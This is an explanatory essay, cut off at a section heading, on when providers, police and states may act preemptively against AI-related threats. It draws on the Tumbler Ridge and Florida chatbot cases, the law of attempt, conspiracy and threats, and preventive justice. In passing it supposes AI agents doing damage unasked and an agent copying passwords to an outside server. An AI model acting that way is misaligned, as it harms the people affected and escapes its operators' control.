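# When preemptive action against suspected AI-driven threats is justified

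## What counts as preemptive action, and two cases

Preemptive action is a measure taken against a suspected threat before the harm occurs. The police act preemptively when they arrest a man on his way to plant a bomb, and a state does so when it strikes an army that is about to invade. Criminal lawyers, philosophers and international lawyers have long argued about when such action is justified. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models and offer access to them, known as providers, now face the same question, because their automated systems scan what users write and some users want help with serious harm. Anthropic (2025), the provider of the AI model Claude, described a large-scale extortion operation, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea and a sale of ransomware, all of which used its model. AI-driven threats include this kind of misuse and also the damage that an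 AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step direction, may do without being asked.

### Two cases

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to tell the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

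On 10 February 2026 the account's user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) gives the toll as eight victims and the suspect. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that under its revised rules OpenAI would now report the June account to the police. DW reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town for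 not having reported it.

The police had also taken a preemptive measure. Global News quoted an RCMP commander as saying that officers had seized firearms at the home a couple of years earlier and that the lawful owner had successfully petitioned for their return. Whether one of the returned guns was used in the attack is disputed.

The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, separates what OpenAI admits from what the families and the province allege in their lawsuits. OpenAI admits that it closed the account and did not tell the police. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided against a report, or whether a report would have stopped the attack.

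The Florida case went the other way. According to the arrest report, a woman wrote to Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human review team reported them to law enforcement, and deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". On 30 September prosecutors filed a felony charge under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats. *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the statute requires a communication that another person may view, so it is uncertain whether a message to a chatbot is a crime under it. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. News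 outlets do not appear to have reported the outcome, and the charge remains unproven. *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counted at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August.

On the established facts, neither chatbot carried out any violence. In each case a user wrote something alarming and the provider saw it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to illustrate two possible errors. A company that stays silent may fail to prevent killings, and a company that reports a user may bring the police to someone who wrote threats but prepared nothing. The cases are a poor guide to how often either error happens. OpenAI's decision became news because the user went on to kill, and the public knows little about users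 who did nothing after a provider closed their accounts. In the Florida case, nobody can say what the woman would have done if Anthropic had not intervened, because the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the police prevented one or none was coming.

### Who can act, and by what means

A provider sees private conversations and can act on them within minutes under its own terms of service. DW reports that OpenAI scans content in real time, restricts or bans accounts that break its rules, and sends serious cases to human reviewers, who may share account data with the police. Platforms, the online services that host what users post, send or run, have similar powers, but the material is often public. Hosting companies control infrastructure, meaning the servers, domains, networks and credentials through which an attack or an agent runs. They can cut off a machine, though they often know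 little about what it is doing.

The state has stronger powers. Courts can issue search warrants, seizure orders and, in some countries, preventive orders, which restrict a person to avert future harm without a conviction. Police can carry out searches and arrests. Armed forces can disable servers abroad or use physical force, and they rarely need a judge's approval first.

A referral, which is a report that a provider sends to the police on its own initiative, connects the private measures to the public ones. Cheon and colleagues divide the process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. At each stage a different party handles the text for a different purpose. The user writes to get an answer, the reviewer reads to prevent harm, and the prosecutor may use the same words to punish. Cheon and colleagues argue that a good reason for one step does not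 justify the next, so a justified referral does not settle whether prosecutors may build a case on the conversation.

The table ranks the main measures from least to most severe, based on how they affect a person who turns out to be harmless, and shows how easy each is to reverse.

| Measure | Who usually takes it | Cost to a harmless person | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Provider | One answer | At once, by asking again |
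| Limiting access (fewer functions, identity checks) | Provider, platform | Inconvenience, slower work | Within minutes |
| Halting an agent | Provider, platform, the agent's operator | An interrupted task | By a restart, though half-finished work may be lost |
| Suspension | Provider, platform | Loss of the service for a time | Fully, apart from the lost time |
| Ban | Provider, platform | Lasting loss of the service, and of income for those who work with it | Only if an appeal succeeds |
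| Seizing or disabling servers | Hosting company, police with a court order, armed forces | Loss of data and business, also for others on the same machine | Slowly and in part |
| Referral | Provider, platform | A police visit, a search, possibly arrest and a charge | Hardly at all |
| Armed force | Armed forces | Injury or death | Not at all |

The table's order is rough, since a referral that police file and never act on harms the person less than a ban that ends a freelancer's income. Referrals are near the bottom because the provider loses control of them once they are sent. OpenAI could have restored an account it had closed by mistake, but no company can make police disregard a name it has given them. A referral also takes the sender little effort, so it is easy to overuse.

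### How much proof

Lawyers distinguish several levels of certainty and tie each to a degree of intrusion. The lowest usual level is reasonable suspicion, which requires a police officer to have specific facts, more than a hunch, that suggest a person is involved in crime. In the United States, it allows her to stop him briefly and question him. For an arrest or a search warrant, American police need probable cause, a fair probability that the person has committed an offence or that the search will turn up evidence of one. In a civil suit, the claimant must usually show that her account is more likely true than false, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The next level in American courts is clear and convincing evidence, which they require before a state confines someone as mentally ill and dangerous. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable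 doubt.

Confinement of that kind is unusual because it rests on a forecast. Police officers and juries mostly apply the other standards to past or present facts, such as whether a man fired a gun or whether there are drugs in a car. Preemptive action depends on what a person will do, which he may not have decided yet. A reviewer can be certain that a user wrote a sentence but have very little idea whether he means it.

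None of these standards bind a private company when it closes an account, and when it refers a case to police it applies a test largely of its own. OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning. Anthropic's privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, is much wider, allowing disclosure that the company believes in good faith to be "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Cheon and colleagues found that none of 27 public documents from six American AI companies disclosed the specific facts on which a referral depends. Under the US Stored Communications Act, police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of private messages, but a provider may hand them over unasked in an emergency that involves danger of death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots directly. If it does, a referral can give police a conversation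 that they could not otherwise have obtained without probable cause.

Why should a graver measure need more proof? A small calculation gives one answer. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is a real threat, *H* the harm that the measure averts if he is, and *C* the cost it imposes on him if he is not. Acting does more good than harm on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when

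*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With *C* at 10 and *H* at 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, which is close to what many lawyers understand by proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a missed massacre is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, the threshold falls to 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent, and the police would be right to visit roughly a thousand harmless people for each attacker they found.

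Some readers will take that as a case for acting early and often, others as a sign that the calculation has left something out. The size of *H* is a guess, and whoever wants to act can always imagine a larger disaster. The formula also assumes that the measure works. If a police visit stops only one attacker in ten, *H* shrinks to a tenth and the threshold rises about tenfold, to one per cent. A more basic objection is that a person who has done nothing wrong has a claim against being searched or locked up, even when the calculation favours doing so. People who accept this may still use the calculation for refusals and suspensions, where no such right is at stake, and reject it for arrest.

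### Preemption and prevention

Preemptive action in the broad sense is anything done to stop a harm before it happens. Writers on war and self-defence commonly call such action preemption when the harm is imminent, meaning that it is about to happen and waiting would lose the chance to stop it, and prevention when the harm is more remote. Most of them find preemption much easier to justify, because the evidence is better and fewer less forceful alternatives remain when the harm is close. A person who is months away from an attack may also change his mind.

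Judging by the timing, OpenAI's decision in June 2025 concerned prevention, since the account was closed nearly eight months before the shooting. American prosecutors accuse a man of helping Van Rootselaar, and their criminal complaint against him dates the pair's messages about preparing the attack from November 2025 onwards. If the planning began then, reviewers who searched the June conversations for an imminent plan may have missed nothing, because no plan existed yet. A test that requires imminence excludes people at that stage by design, and the dispute is over whether it should.

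Imminence has two parts, how near the harm is and how near the last chance to stop it is, and that chance can pass well before the harm occurs. An AI agent that is copying passwords to an outside server may do no damage for weeks, yet the operator's one good opportunity to stop it is now. A ban can also be a last chance. When OpenAI closed the account, it lost its view of the user, and because it failed to recognise her second account, June 2025 was the last time its staff knew whom they were dealing with. If the last chance counts towards imminence, a provider about to ban someone has a stronger reason to make a referral than the distance of the harm suggests. But every ban then looks like a last chance, so the imminence condition no longer excludes much.

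The main positions differ on how early someone may intervene and against what. On the strictest view, the state must wait for a crime, although attempt, conspiracy and threats are crimes that people commit well before any injury. Defenders of preventive justice would let courts restrict people sooner, within limits. Some argue that providers may end service on suspicion, some that they must also warn the police, and some that AI agents and models may be stopped sooner than people. When the danger comes from infrastructure or a foreign state, the debate is about disabling servers and networks before an attack and about anticipatory self-defence, a state's use of force against an armed attack that has not yet begun. The positions also differ on how often suspicion is wrong, whether early action prevents the harm, and whether safeguards can contain error and abuse.

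## The view that action must wait for a crime: attempt, conspiracy and threats

If the state must wait for a crime before it acts, how early the police can intervene depends on when conduct becomes an attempt, a conspiracy or a criminal threat, and courts have set those points quite differently.

### The case for waiting

Nobody can see an intention, so a state that punishes intentions has to infer them from what people say, read and search for. It will punish many people who would never have acted. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Judge Barrington Parker's majority opinion objected to giving the government "the power to punish us for our thoughts and not our actions". He accepted that violent fantasies about women do real harm to society, but he did not think federal criminal law has to address every harm.

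People also change their minds. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit appeals court wrote that the law does not punish a man merely for saying he wants to kill someone because "most such talk doesn't lead to action". If the police arrest him at the talking stage, nobody will learn whether he would have stopped by himself. Posner gave no figures. Parker quoted an earlier judge's remark that most people with criminal fantasies "probably" refrain from acting on them, which is no more precise. The claim is plausible, but it rests on judicial experience, and judges rarely meet the people who talked and then did nothing.

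The remaining argument concerns who decides what justifies action. A legislature defines crimes in advance and for everyone, so anyone can find out what is prohibited. Requiring conduct also protects people whom others find repellent. The trial judge in *Valle* worried that the jury had convicted out of "disgust and revulsion", and that prosecutors had held the defendant to a higher standard because he was a police officer. A provider's reviewers read equally disturbing material and apply referral criteria, but Cheon and colleagues found that the companies do not publish the details of those criteria.

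### Attempt

A person commits an attempt when he intends a crime and goes far enough towards committing it. He must usually intend the whole crime. In English law, a man who means only to seriously injure his victim is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but for attempted murder the prosecution must prove that he meant to kill. The crime need not have been possible. Under section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, which applies in England and Wales, a court judges the defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. American courts reach the same result in police stings, where the supposed victim is an officer and nobody could have completed the crime.

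The older test for attempt is proximity, under which a court measures how near the defendant came to completing the crime. The usual example is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them carrying guns, drove around the city looking for a man who was due to collect a payroll of about $1,200. They tried the bank and several building sites while two police officers followed them. When Rizzo ran into a building, the officers arrested all four. The payroll man was not there, and apparently nobody had yet drawn the money from the bank.

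Judge Crane had no doubt that the men meant to commit robbery, but he held that they had not attempted it because they had never come "dangerously near" to taking the money. On his reasoning, a man who arms himself and sets out to kill someone but cannot find him has not attempted murder. Crane nonetheless praised the police for preventing a serious crime and noted that the state could still convict two of the men of carrying pistols illegally. New York rewrote its penal law in 1965, but its courts kept asking whether a defendant had come dangerously near to the crime.

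For an attempt, English law requires an act "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. Some judges have read this test as narrowly as the proximity test, though its wording sounds broader. In *Regina v Campbell*, reported in 1991, police had seen a man in a crash helmet and sunglasses lurking near a small post office. He came back with an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier. Officers stopped him within a yard of the door, and he admitted that he had planned a robbery. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery. Lord Justice Watkins reasoned that the man had not reached the place where he could carry out the offence or done anything hostile towards anyone behind the counter.

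In *R v Geddes* (1996), the defendant entered a school with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape in his rucksack. The evidence suggested that he had waited in a lavatory cubicle, but he never spoke to or confronted a pupil. The Court of Appeal accepted that his intention was clear and found that he had equipped himself and put himself in a position to commit the crime. It still quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment, because he had not moved from planning and preparation into execution. Parliament responded by creating an offence of trespass with intent to commit a sexual offence, one of a growing number of offences that criminalise preparation.

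Judges can apply the same words more broadly, as the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland did under an identical statutory test in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011). In 2006 Stone went to Parliament Buildings at Stormont with home-made bombs, knives, an axe and an imitation gun. He had posted letters to two newspapers saying he meant to assassinate the politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness. Security guards overpowered him in the entrance after he lit a fuse on a bag of explosives, which he meant as a diversion. His targets were about 40 metres of corridor away. The court upheld his convictions for attempted murder because lighting the fuse was part of carrying out the plan. It rejected the idea that *Geddes* requires the defendant to have done the last act before the crime, but it expressed no view on whether Stone had already committed an attempt when he arrived with his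 weapons.

Stone's letters did much to prove his intention. A chat log can do the same in an attempt case, but the prosecution must still show an act by the defendant that went beyond preparation.

American reformers moved the line back. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) reprints, with explanatory notes, a model statute that the institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. Under section 5.01 a person commits an attempt if he takes a substantial step in a course of conduct that he plans to end in the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative" of his criminal purpose. A proximity test concerns how much the defendant still has to do, while the Code is concerned with what he has already done and how clearly it confirms what he is after. It lists conduct that may be enough if it meets that condition:

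- lying in wait for, searching for or following the intended victim
- enticing the victim to the place chosen for the crime
- reconnoitring that place
- unlawfully entering a building or vehicle where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials made specially for the crime, or that can serve the person no lawful purpose in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials for the crime at or near the chosen place, again with no lawful purpose
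- soliciting an innocent agent, such as a duped courier, to carry out part of the crime

Rizzo was searching for his victim, Campbell was at the post office door with his gun and note, and Geddes was hiding in the school, arguably lying in wait. All three escaped conviction for attempt, but a jury applying the Code could have convicted each of them.

The Code imposes liability earlier, but it also allows a defence of abandonment. A person who has taken a substantial step escapes conviction for attempt if he gives up his plan completely and voluntarily. The defence fails if he stopped because he feared that the police were about to catch him, or because he had decided to wait for a better moment or a different victim. English law has no such defence, so although its definition of attempt is narrower, a person who has gone far enough to be guilty remains guilty if he changes his mind.

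*Gladish* shows what counts as a substantial step when nearly all the evidence is typed. In an internet chat room, Brian Gladish, 35, met a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl. He described in explicit terms what he wanted to do with her, and she agreed to have sex. He talked about perhaps travelling to meet her in a couple of weeks, but they fixed no time or place. A jury convicted him of attempting to entice a minor, but the Seventh Circuit ordered his acquittal on that charge because his messages did not amount to a substantial step.

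Posner held that a substantial step is conduct that shows the defendant is genuinely dangerous. Travelling to a meeting, agreeing on a time and place, booking a hotel, or buying a gift or a train ticket would have been enough, for example, but Gladish had done none of these. His talk was as consistent with getting satisfaction from the chat itself as with planning a crime. If speech alone could be the substantial step, Posner wrote, anyone who said he was planning to rob a bank would be guilty of attempted bank robbery, even if he said it often and never acted.

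He accepted that words can count, and distinguished a case in which a man had written flattering letters to a boy he already knew, proposing a summer visit and suggesting the boy might get a motorcycle. Those letters were the means of committing the crime, which was enticement, and the man could do little more from a distance. Similarly, a message to a chatbot that itself carries out part of a crime, such as an instruction to an AI agent to empty someone's bank account, is different from a message that describes a crime.

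Courts have not applied the distinction evenly. In *United States v. Zawada*, decided soon after *Gladish*, the Seventh Circuit repeated that mere talk in a chat room is not enough. The Indiana Lawyer's *Men took substantial steps to commit crime* reports that the court nevertheless upheld the convictions of Donald Zawada, who had discussed a meeting with a supposed girl, and Derek Davey, who had driven to where he thought another one lived. Procedure may explain part of the result in Zawada's case, because the court first had to consider whether he had kept his right to raise the point. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, affirmed the attempt convictions of a man named Lee, who argued that he had only spoken. He had repeatedly discussed with an undercover inspector how and when he might have access to her fictitious daughters, sent explicit images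 of himself and asked for photographs of the girls. The law separates planning from crime, but whether a defendant has crossed the line depends partly on where he lives.

### Conspiracy and solicitation

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Because the agreement is itself the offence, the police can arrest two plotters who have not yet bought, built or scouted anything. Many American statutes also require an overt act, a step by any one of the plotters to advance the plan, but the step can be small and lawful, such as a phone call. The Model Penal Code doesn't require one for the most serious felonies, and English law never does. Lawyers usually justify punishing the agreement itself by saying that people who have promised each other to commit a crime find it harder to back out, and that a group can do more damage than one person.

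Jurisdictions divide on whether someone can be guilty of conspiracy when the other party is only pretending to agree. Under a bilateral rule, at least two people must genuinely agree, so a man who plots only with an undercover officer is not guilty of conspiracy. Under a unilateral rule, which the Model Penal Code adopted, he is guilty because he agreed, whatever the officer intended. The Second Circuit follows the bilateral rule, which mattered in *Valle*.

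Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, exchanged messages on a fetish website about kidnapping, torturing and eating women he knew. His wife discovered this after she put spyware on their shared laptop, and she contacted the federal authorities. FBI agents read thousands of his messages to 24 people. They judged that his conversations with 21 of them were role play and that those with the other three were a real plot. Prosecutors built their case on about 40 messages. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court agreed, with one judge dissenting.

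The majority could not tell the "real" messages from the "fantasy" ones. Both sets included photographs of real women, negotiations over kidnapping fees, discussion of chloroform and claims of surveillance. One evening in July 2012, Valle discussed kidnapping the same woman in a "real" conversation and, an hour later, in a "fantasy" one. The supposedly real plots required him to lure his wife to India or Pakistan, seize a second woman in Manhattan and take a third from her home in Ohio, all on the same day. The human-sized oven he boasted of did not exist. He did not know his correspondents' real names, never spoke to them by phone and never tried to meet them.

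The prosecution also pointed to acts outside the chats, and on this evidence the case was closer. Valle had searched the internet for ways to kidnap someone and make chloroform. He had sent a correspondent in England a document headed as a blueprint for abducting a former classmate, with a target date, and less than two weeks later he had lunch with her in Maryland. The dissenting judge thought a jury could convict on that evidence. The majority answered that he had brought his wife and baby to the lunch, that he had concealed the woman's address and surname from his correspondent, and that the target date passed without either man mentioning it. The majority accepted that internet searches can be evidence of intent, but held that searches alone do not prove it.

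*Valle* shows how hard it can be to judge danger from text. Eight to ten agents and two prosecutors, with the full record and plenty of time, sorted the messages into real and fantasy, and two levels of court could find no basis for the distinction. A reviewer at a provider usually has much less to go on. However, the judges were applying the criminal standard of proof, and nothing in their reasoning implies that Valle's wife was wrong to leave or that the FBI was wrong to investigate. The early intervention put Valle in pretrial detention for 20 months. The appeals court reversed his one remaining conviction, for searching a police database without a proper purpose.

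Under the bilateral rule, a person almost certainly cannot conspire with a chatbot, because two people must agree and a chatbot is not a person in law. The unilateral rule does not help a prosecutor much either. It removes the need to prove that the other party was sincere, but the Code still refers to agreeing with another "person", which it defines to cover human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations.

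Solicitation, the crime of asking someone else to commit a crime, has the same limit. Section 5.02 of the Code covers a person who commands, encourages or requests "another person" to commit an offence, even if the message never arrives. Someone who writes to a bot believing it is a human killer for hire might therefore be guilty, since he designed his message to reach a person, but someone who knows he is writing to a machine has not solicited another person.

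That does not leave him free to send an AI agent to do the work. If the agent is a tool, using it is his own act, and the law of attempt applies. Someone who orders an agent to break into a hospital's network, and expects it to proceed without further help, has done everything he planned to do. His order looks much like Stone's fuse. On that reasoning he would be guilty of an attempt even if the model refused, because impossibility is no defence. A defence lawyer would reply that the model's refusal is closer to a human accomplice's, and that a request is not an attempt. Courts do not appear to have settled the point.

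Police therefore cannot use conspiracy law against a lone user who only talks. In the Tumbler Ridge case, American prosecutors say that from November 2025 Van Rootselaar exchanged messages with a man. A court could infer an agreement from messages of that kind, but not from her conversations with ChatGPT in June, however alarming they may have been.

### Threats

A threat can be a crime even if the speaker has no plan to carry it out, because threatening words frighten people and disrupt their lives. Since no such plan is required, police can sometimes arrest someone for a threat earlier than they could for an attempt, and a conviction for a threat shows little about whether the person would have attacked anyone.

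In the United States, the First Amendment limits such laws. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She repeatedly blocked him, and he opened new accounts. Some messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. The Colorado courts had convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware of a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. The prosecution need not prove that he wanted to frighten anyone. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that without this requirement, people unsure how a court would hear their words might avoid lawful speech. She also wrote that whether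 a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it.

There may be no person at the other end of a chatbot conversation, and the Florida prosecution depends on this issue. Under section 836.10 of the *2024 Florida Statutes*, anyone who transmits a threat in writing or in electronic form, whether to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting or terrorist act, commits a second-degree felony if the threat "may be viewed by another person". *Written Threats*, by the Florida law firm Hussein & Webber, lists the sending and the possibility of viewing as separate elements, so a prosecutor must prove both.

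The woman's alleged words fit the statute if she meant them literally, and her later message about a gun makes it harder to call them a figure of speech. She also transmitted them, since they left her device for a company's servers. It is less clear whether another person might view them. Cheon and colleagues point out that what people write to a chatbot is neither addressed to a particular person nor posted for others to read, yet the company stores it where its reviewers can see it.

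A prosecutor can argue that the statute's plain wording, "may be viewed", does not require an intended reader, and in this case people did view the messages, first at Anthropic and then at the sheriff's office. The defence can answer that this reading would also make a felony of an angry email draft that is never sent, or an angry entry in an online diary, because staff at the company storing it may be able to open it. Anthropic delivered the words to the people they concerned, and without its referral the sheriff's deputies would probably never have read them.

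*Counterman* gives the defence a second argument. Someone who thinks only a machine will read her words can hardly be aware of a risk that people will take them as a threat. The prosecution would have to show she knew staff might read the conversation, perhaps by pointing to Anthropic's published policies, though many users never open them. After the arrest, Sheriff Carmine Marceno said that "users need to understand that you are never truly anonymous" (quoted by Constantin), which suggests that users do not yet understand this.

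None of the other offences fits her case on the reported facts. She had no human partner, so there was no conspiracy. Talk of an attack like hers is not an attempt under *Gladish*, and acquiring a gun, if she did, is lawful for most adults in Florida and still some way short of an attack. News reports do not suggest that she ever set out for the sheriff's office. If a court decides that a chat with an AI is not viewable by another person under the statute, the strict view implies that the police could have talked to her but not charged her with a crime.

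### Two sequences, step by step

American police need probable cause for an arrest, so the test for the offence also determines when they can first lawfully make one. English police can act earlier, because the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets them arrest someone they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence, if the arrest is necessary, even though a court could not yet convict that person of an attempt.

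Suppose a man asks a chatbot about past workplace shootings. He then names the warehouse that dismissed him, asks for its layout and writes that he has bought a rifle. A week later, he drives there with the rifle.

His questions about past attacks are lawful under every test, as they would be for a journalist or a novelist. Naming the warehouse is not an offence unless he also says he will attack it, in which case threat law may apply, subject to the doubts about who can view a chat. His request for the layout is the first act that a prosecutor could describe as reconnoitring, which is on the Model Penal Code's list. But the request must also strongly corroborate a criminal purpose, and judges who followed *Gladish* and *Valle* would probably find that typing it was not enough.

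The rifle strengthens the case for arrest only if it exists, and the police can check his claim about it with local dealers. A confirmed purchase, together with his declared purpose, would be the kind of conduct Posner had in mind when he mentioned buying a ticket. But a rifle at home has lawful uses, and the Code's examples of possession cover things that have no lawful use in the circumstances. An officer could argue for arrest at this stage, though the argument might fail.

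Once the man sets out with the rifle, he has taken a substantial step on almost any reading of the Code. Under *Rizzo* he is still only preparing until he arrives and there are people within his reach, when he comes dangerously near to the crime. He reaches that point sooner than the burglars in Crane's example, who do not know where their building is, because he has the address. On the narrow English reading, he could apparently carry the rifle to the door, as Campbell did with his imitation gun, and even wait inside, as Geddes did, without committing an attempt. An English court might well reject that result, since judges can draw the line earlier when the intended crime is graver, and *Stone* leaves them free to do so. Either way, the police could arrest him on the road for being about to commit an offence or for having the gun.

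In the second sequence, a computer criminal writes malware, scans a company's network for weaknesses and then sends its staff phishing messages to trick them into opening a file or giving up a password. Under the Model Penal Code, even the first step can be a substantial step if the purpose is clear, because malware made for one intrusion is material specially designed for an unlawful use. The purpose must be clear because security researchers write similar code. Scanning the network resembles reconnoitring and strengthens the case. Under a proximity test, the scan would not be enough, because it is closer to Rizzo's drive around the city in search of a victim.

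If the malware is attached, sending the mail is likely to satisfy all three attempt tests, because the attacker has then launched the attack and needs only a victim's mistake. If the mail asks only for passwords, an English defence lawyer could cite *R v Gullefer* (1990). In that case, a man who had bet on a greyhound race jumped onto the track fence to distract the dogs, hoping that the organisers would declare the race void and bookmakers would have to return his stake. The Court of Appeal held that he had not yet embarked on stealing the money. A phisher who has not yet used a password is in a similar position, at least with respect to the break-in. Under the Criminal Attempts Act, an attempt made in England or Wales to impair a foreign computer counts even where the completed offence would not be triable in England or Wales.

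The table gives the earliest point at which someone would have a reasonable case that each offence had occurred.

| Test | Man with the rifle | Sender of phishing mail |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity (*Rizzo*) | On arrival, with people in reach | When he sends the mail |
| More than merely preparatory (England and Wales) | Possibly on arrival; on the narrow reading, at the first hostile act inside | When he sends the mail, with doubt if it only asks for passwords |
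| Substantial step (Model Penal Code) | Arguably on a confirmed purchase; clearly once he travels armed | When he writes the malware, if his purpose is clear; more safely at the scan |
| Conspiracy | Never, if he plans only with a chatbot | Never, if he works only with a chatbot |
| Threat (Florida) | When he states that he will attack, if the chat counts as viewable | Never, unless he threatens violence |

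### When the steps take minutes

The main objection to waiting is that AI shortens the time between preparation and harm. A rule that lets police act only when a crime is nearly complete works only if they still have time to stop it. The officers in *Rizzo* could follow the car and choose when to act because the robbers had to cross a city. An AI agent might write the malware, scan the network and send the email in one run, so police who had to wait until the email was sent would be too late to prevent the damage.

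The objection is strong for computer crime and weaker for violence. A chatbot can shorten the planning of a shooting, but the man must still get a weapon and travel, and those are the steps at which the law of attempt begins to apply. For violence, AI changes who knows about the planning. The provider may see the first four steps of the sequence but never the fifth, because it cannot follow him when he travels. The strict view requires somebody to be watching when he begins the attempt, which is less likely if the provider keeps what it saw to itself.

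Defenders of the line can reply that it governs punishment, and arrest as the first step towards it, but need not govern milder measures. Crane saw no contradiction in thanking the police for stopping Rizzo and then reversing his conviction. On the same reasoning, a provider may refuse to supply the layout or close the account without waiting for a substantial step, and police officers may knock on a door and ask questions. In the phishing case, blocking the mail protects the company's staff even if no one can yet convict the sender. Speed is then a reason to take quick, reversible measures, but not to convict people sooner.

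The reply works only for mild measures. An arrest is not formally a punishment, but Valle spent 20 months in custody because of messages that two courts could not distinguish from fantasy. The gap in *Rizzo* was also narrower than it looks, since the police could charge two of the four men over their pistols. They could not bring such a charge against a suspect who owns his rifle lawfully and has written nothing that counts as a threat. If they believe he is dangerous, they can visit and watch him, but only while they have enough officers to do so.

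## The preventive justice view: acting earlier, within limits

The criminal law can do little about a man who lawfully owns a rifle and has threatened nobody, even if he has asked a chatbot for the layout of the warehouse that fired him. Defenders of preventive justice think the state may restrict such a man before he commits a crime, as long as it accepts limits on how it does so. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner set out the best-known version of this view in *Preventive Justice* (2014).

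### Two duties

Ashworth and Zedner, both Oxford criminal lawyers, begin with the state's duty to protect people from harm. A government that could have stopped a bombing but chose to wait and prosecute the bomber has failed the people who died. The state also has a duty to respect individuals' rights, which Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive Justice*, calls a duty of justice. The two duties conflict when people fear someone who hasn't yet done anything. Ashworth and Zedner complain that the state usually puts protection first. This is understandable, since voters are more likely to notice an attack than a harmless man under curfew.

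States have long tried to prevent harm as well as punish it. Carvalho credits the book with tracing prevention back through the first British police force and the writings of Bentham and Mill, against the common view that the turn to prevention over the last 30 years is unprecedented. Even William Blackstone, who feared punishing the innocent, held that preventive justice is "preferable in all respects to punishing justice". He was thinking mainly of a fairly mild measure, in which magistrates made a suspicious person pledge money that he would keep the peace. The summary of the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project*, the three-year study behind the book, does not adopt his view. It points out that coercion in the name of security can reduce an older kind of security, the individual's security from the state.

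### What the principles demand

Ashworth and Zedner examine each kind of power separately, from stop and search to quarantine, but the limits they propose fall under six headings.

Ashworth and Zedner start from a presumption of harmlessness, so the state needs evidence that a particular person is dangerous and cannot rely on that person's membership of a group that often causes trouble. Before a long detention, Ashworth and Zedner would normally expect the person to have already committed a serious violent offence.

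Necessity requires that ordinary means be inadequate. In the warehouse case, officers would first have to consider charging the man with something, talking to him, or warning the warehouse. If none of that would be enough, the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would work, so a court should not confine him to his home if taking away his rifle removes the danger. Proportionality rules out even that measure if it is too severe for the harm it would avert. For example, a year's curfew would be wrong even if it were the only way to stop a determined graffiti artist.

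Procedural protection covers notice, a lawyer, an independent judge, and a chance to answer the evidence. Legislatures can avoid criminal procedure by calling a measure "civil". Ashworth and Zedner argue that the safeguards should depend on what the measure does to the person, regardless of its label.

Review is necessary because people change. A preventive measure needs an end date, and the state should have to justify it again to continue it. England's sentences of imprisonment for public protection, which judges imposed from 2005, had no end date. Offenders stayed in prison until the Parole Board judged them safe, and many could not get places on the courses they needed to show that they were. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that three of them had suffered arbitrary detention, and Parliament abolished the sentence that year, though not for those already serving it.

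James Chalmers, in a review that the bookseller Akademika reproduces, values the six principles for showing which factors should count, though they do not produce answers mechanically. He gives the example of the official reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, whom Ashworth and Zedner criticise for relying on cost when he evaluated restrictions on suspects. On their approach, the higher cost of surveillance is not a reason to restrict a suspect.

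### Offences of preparation and possession

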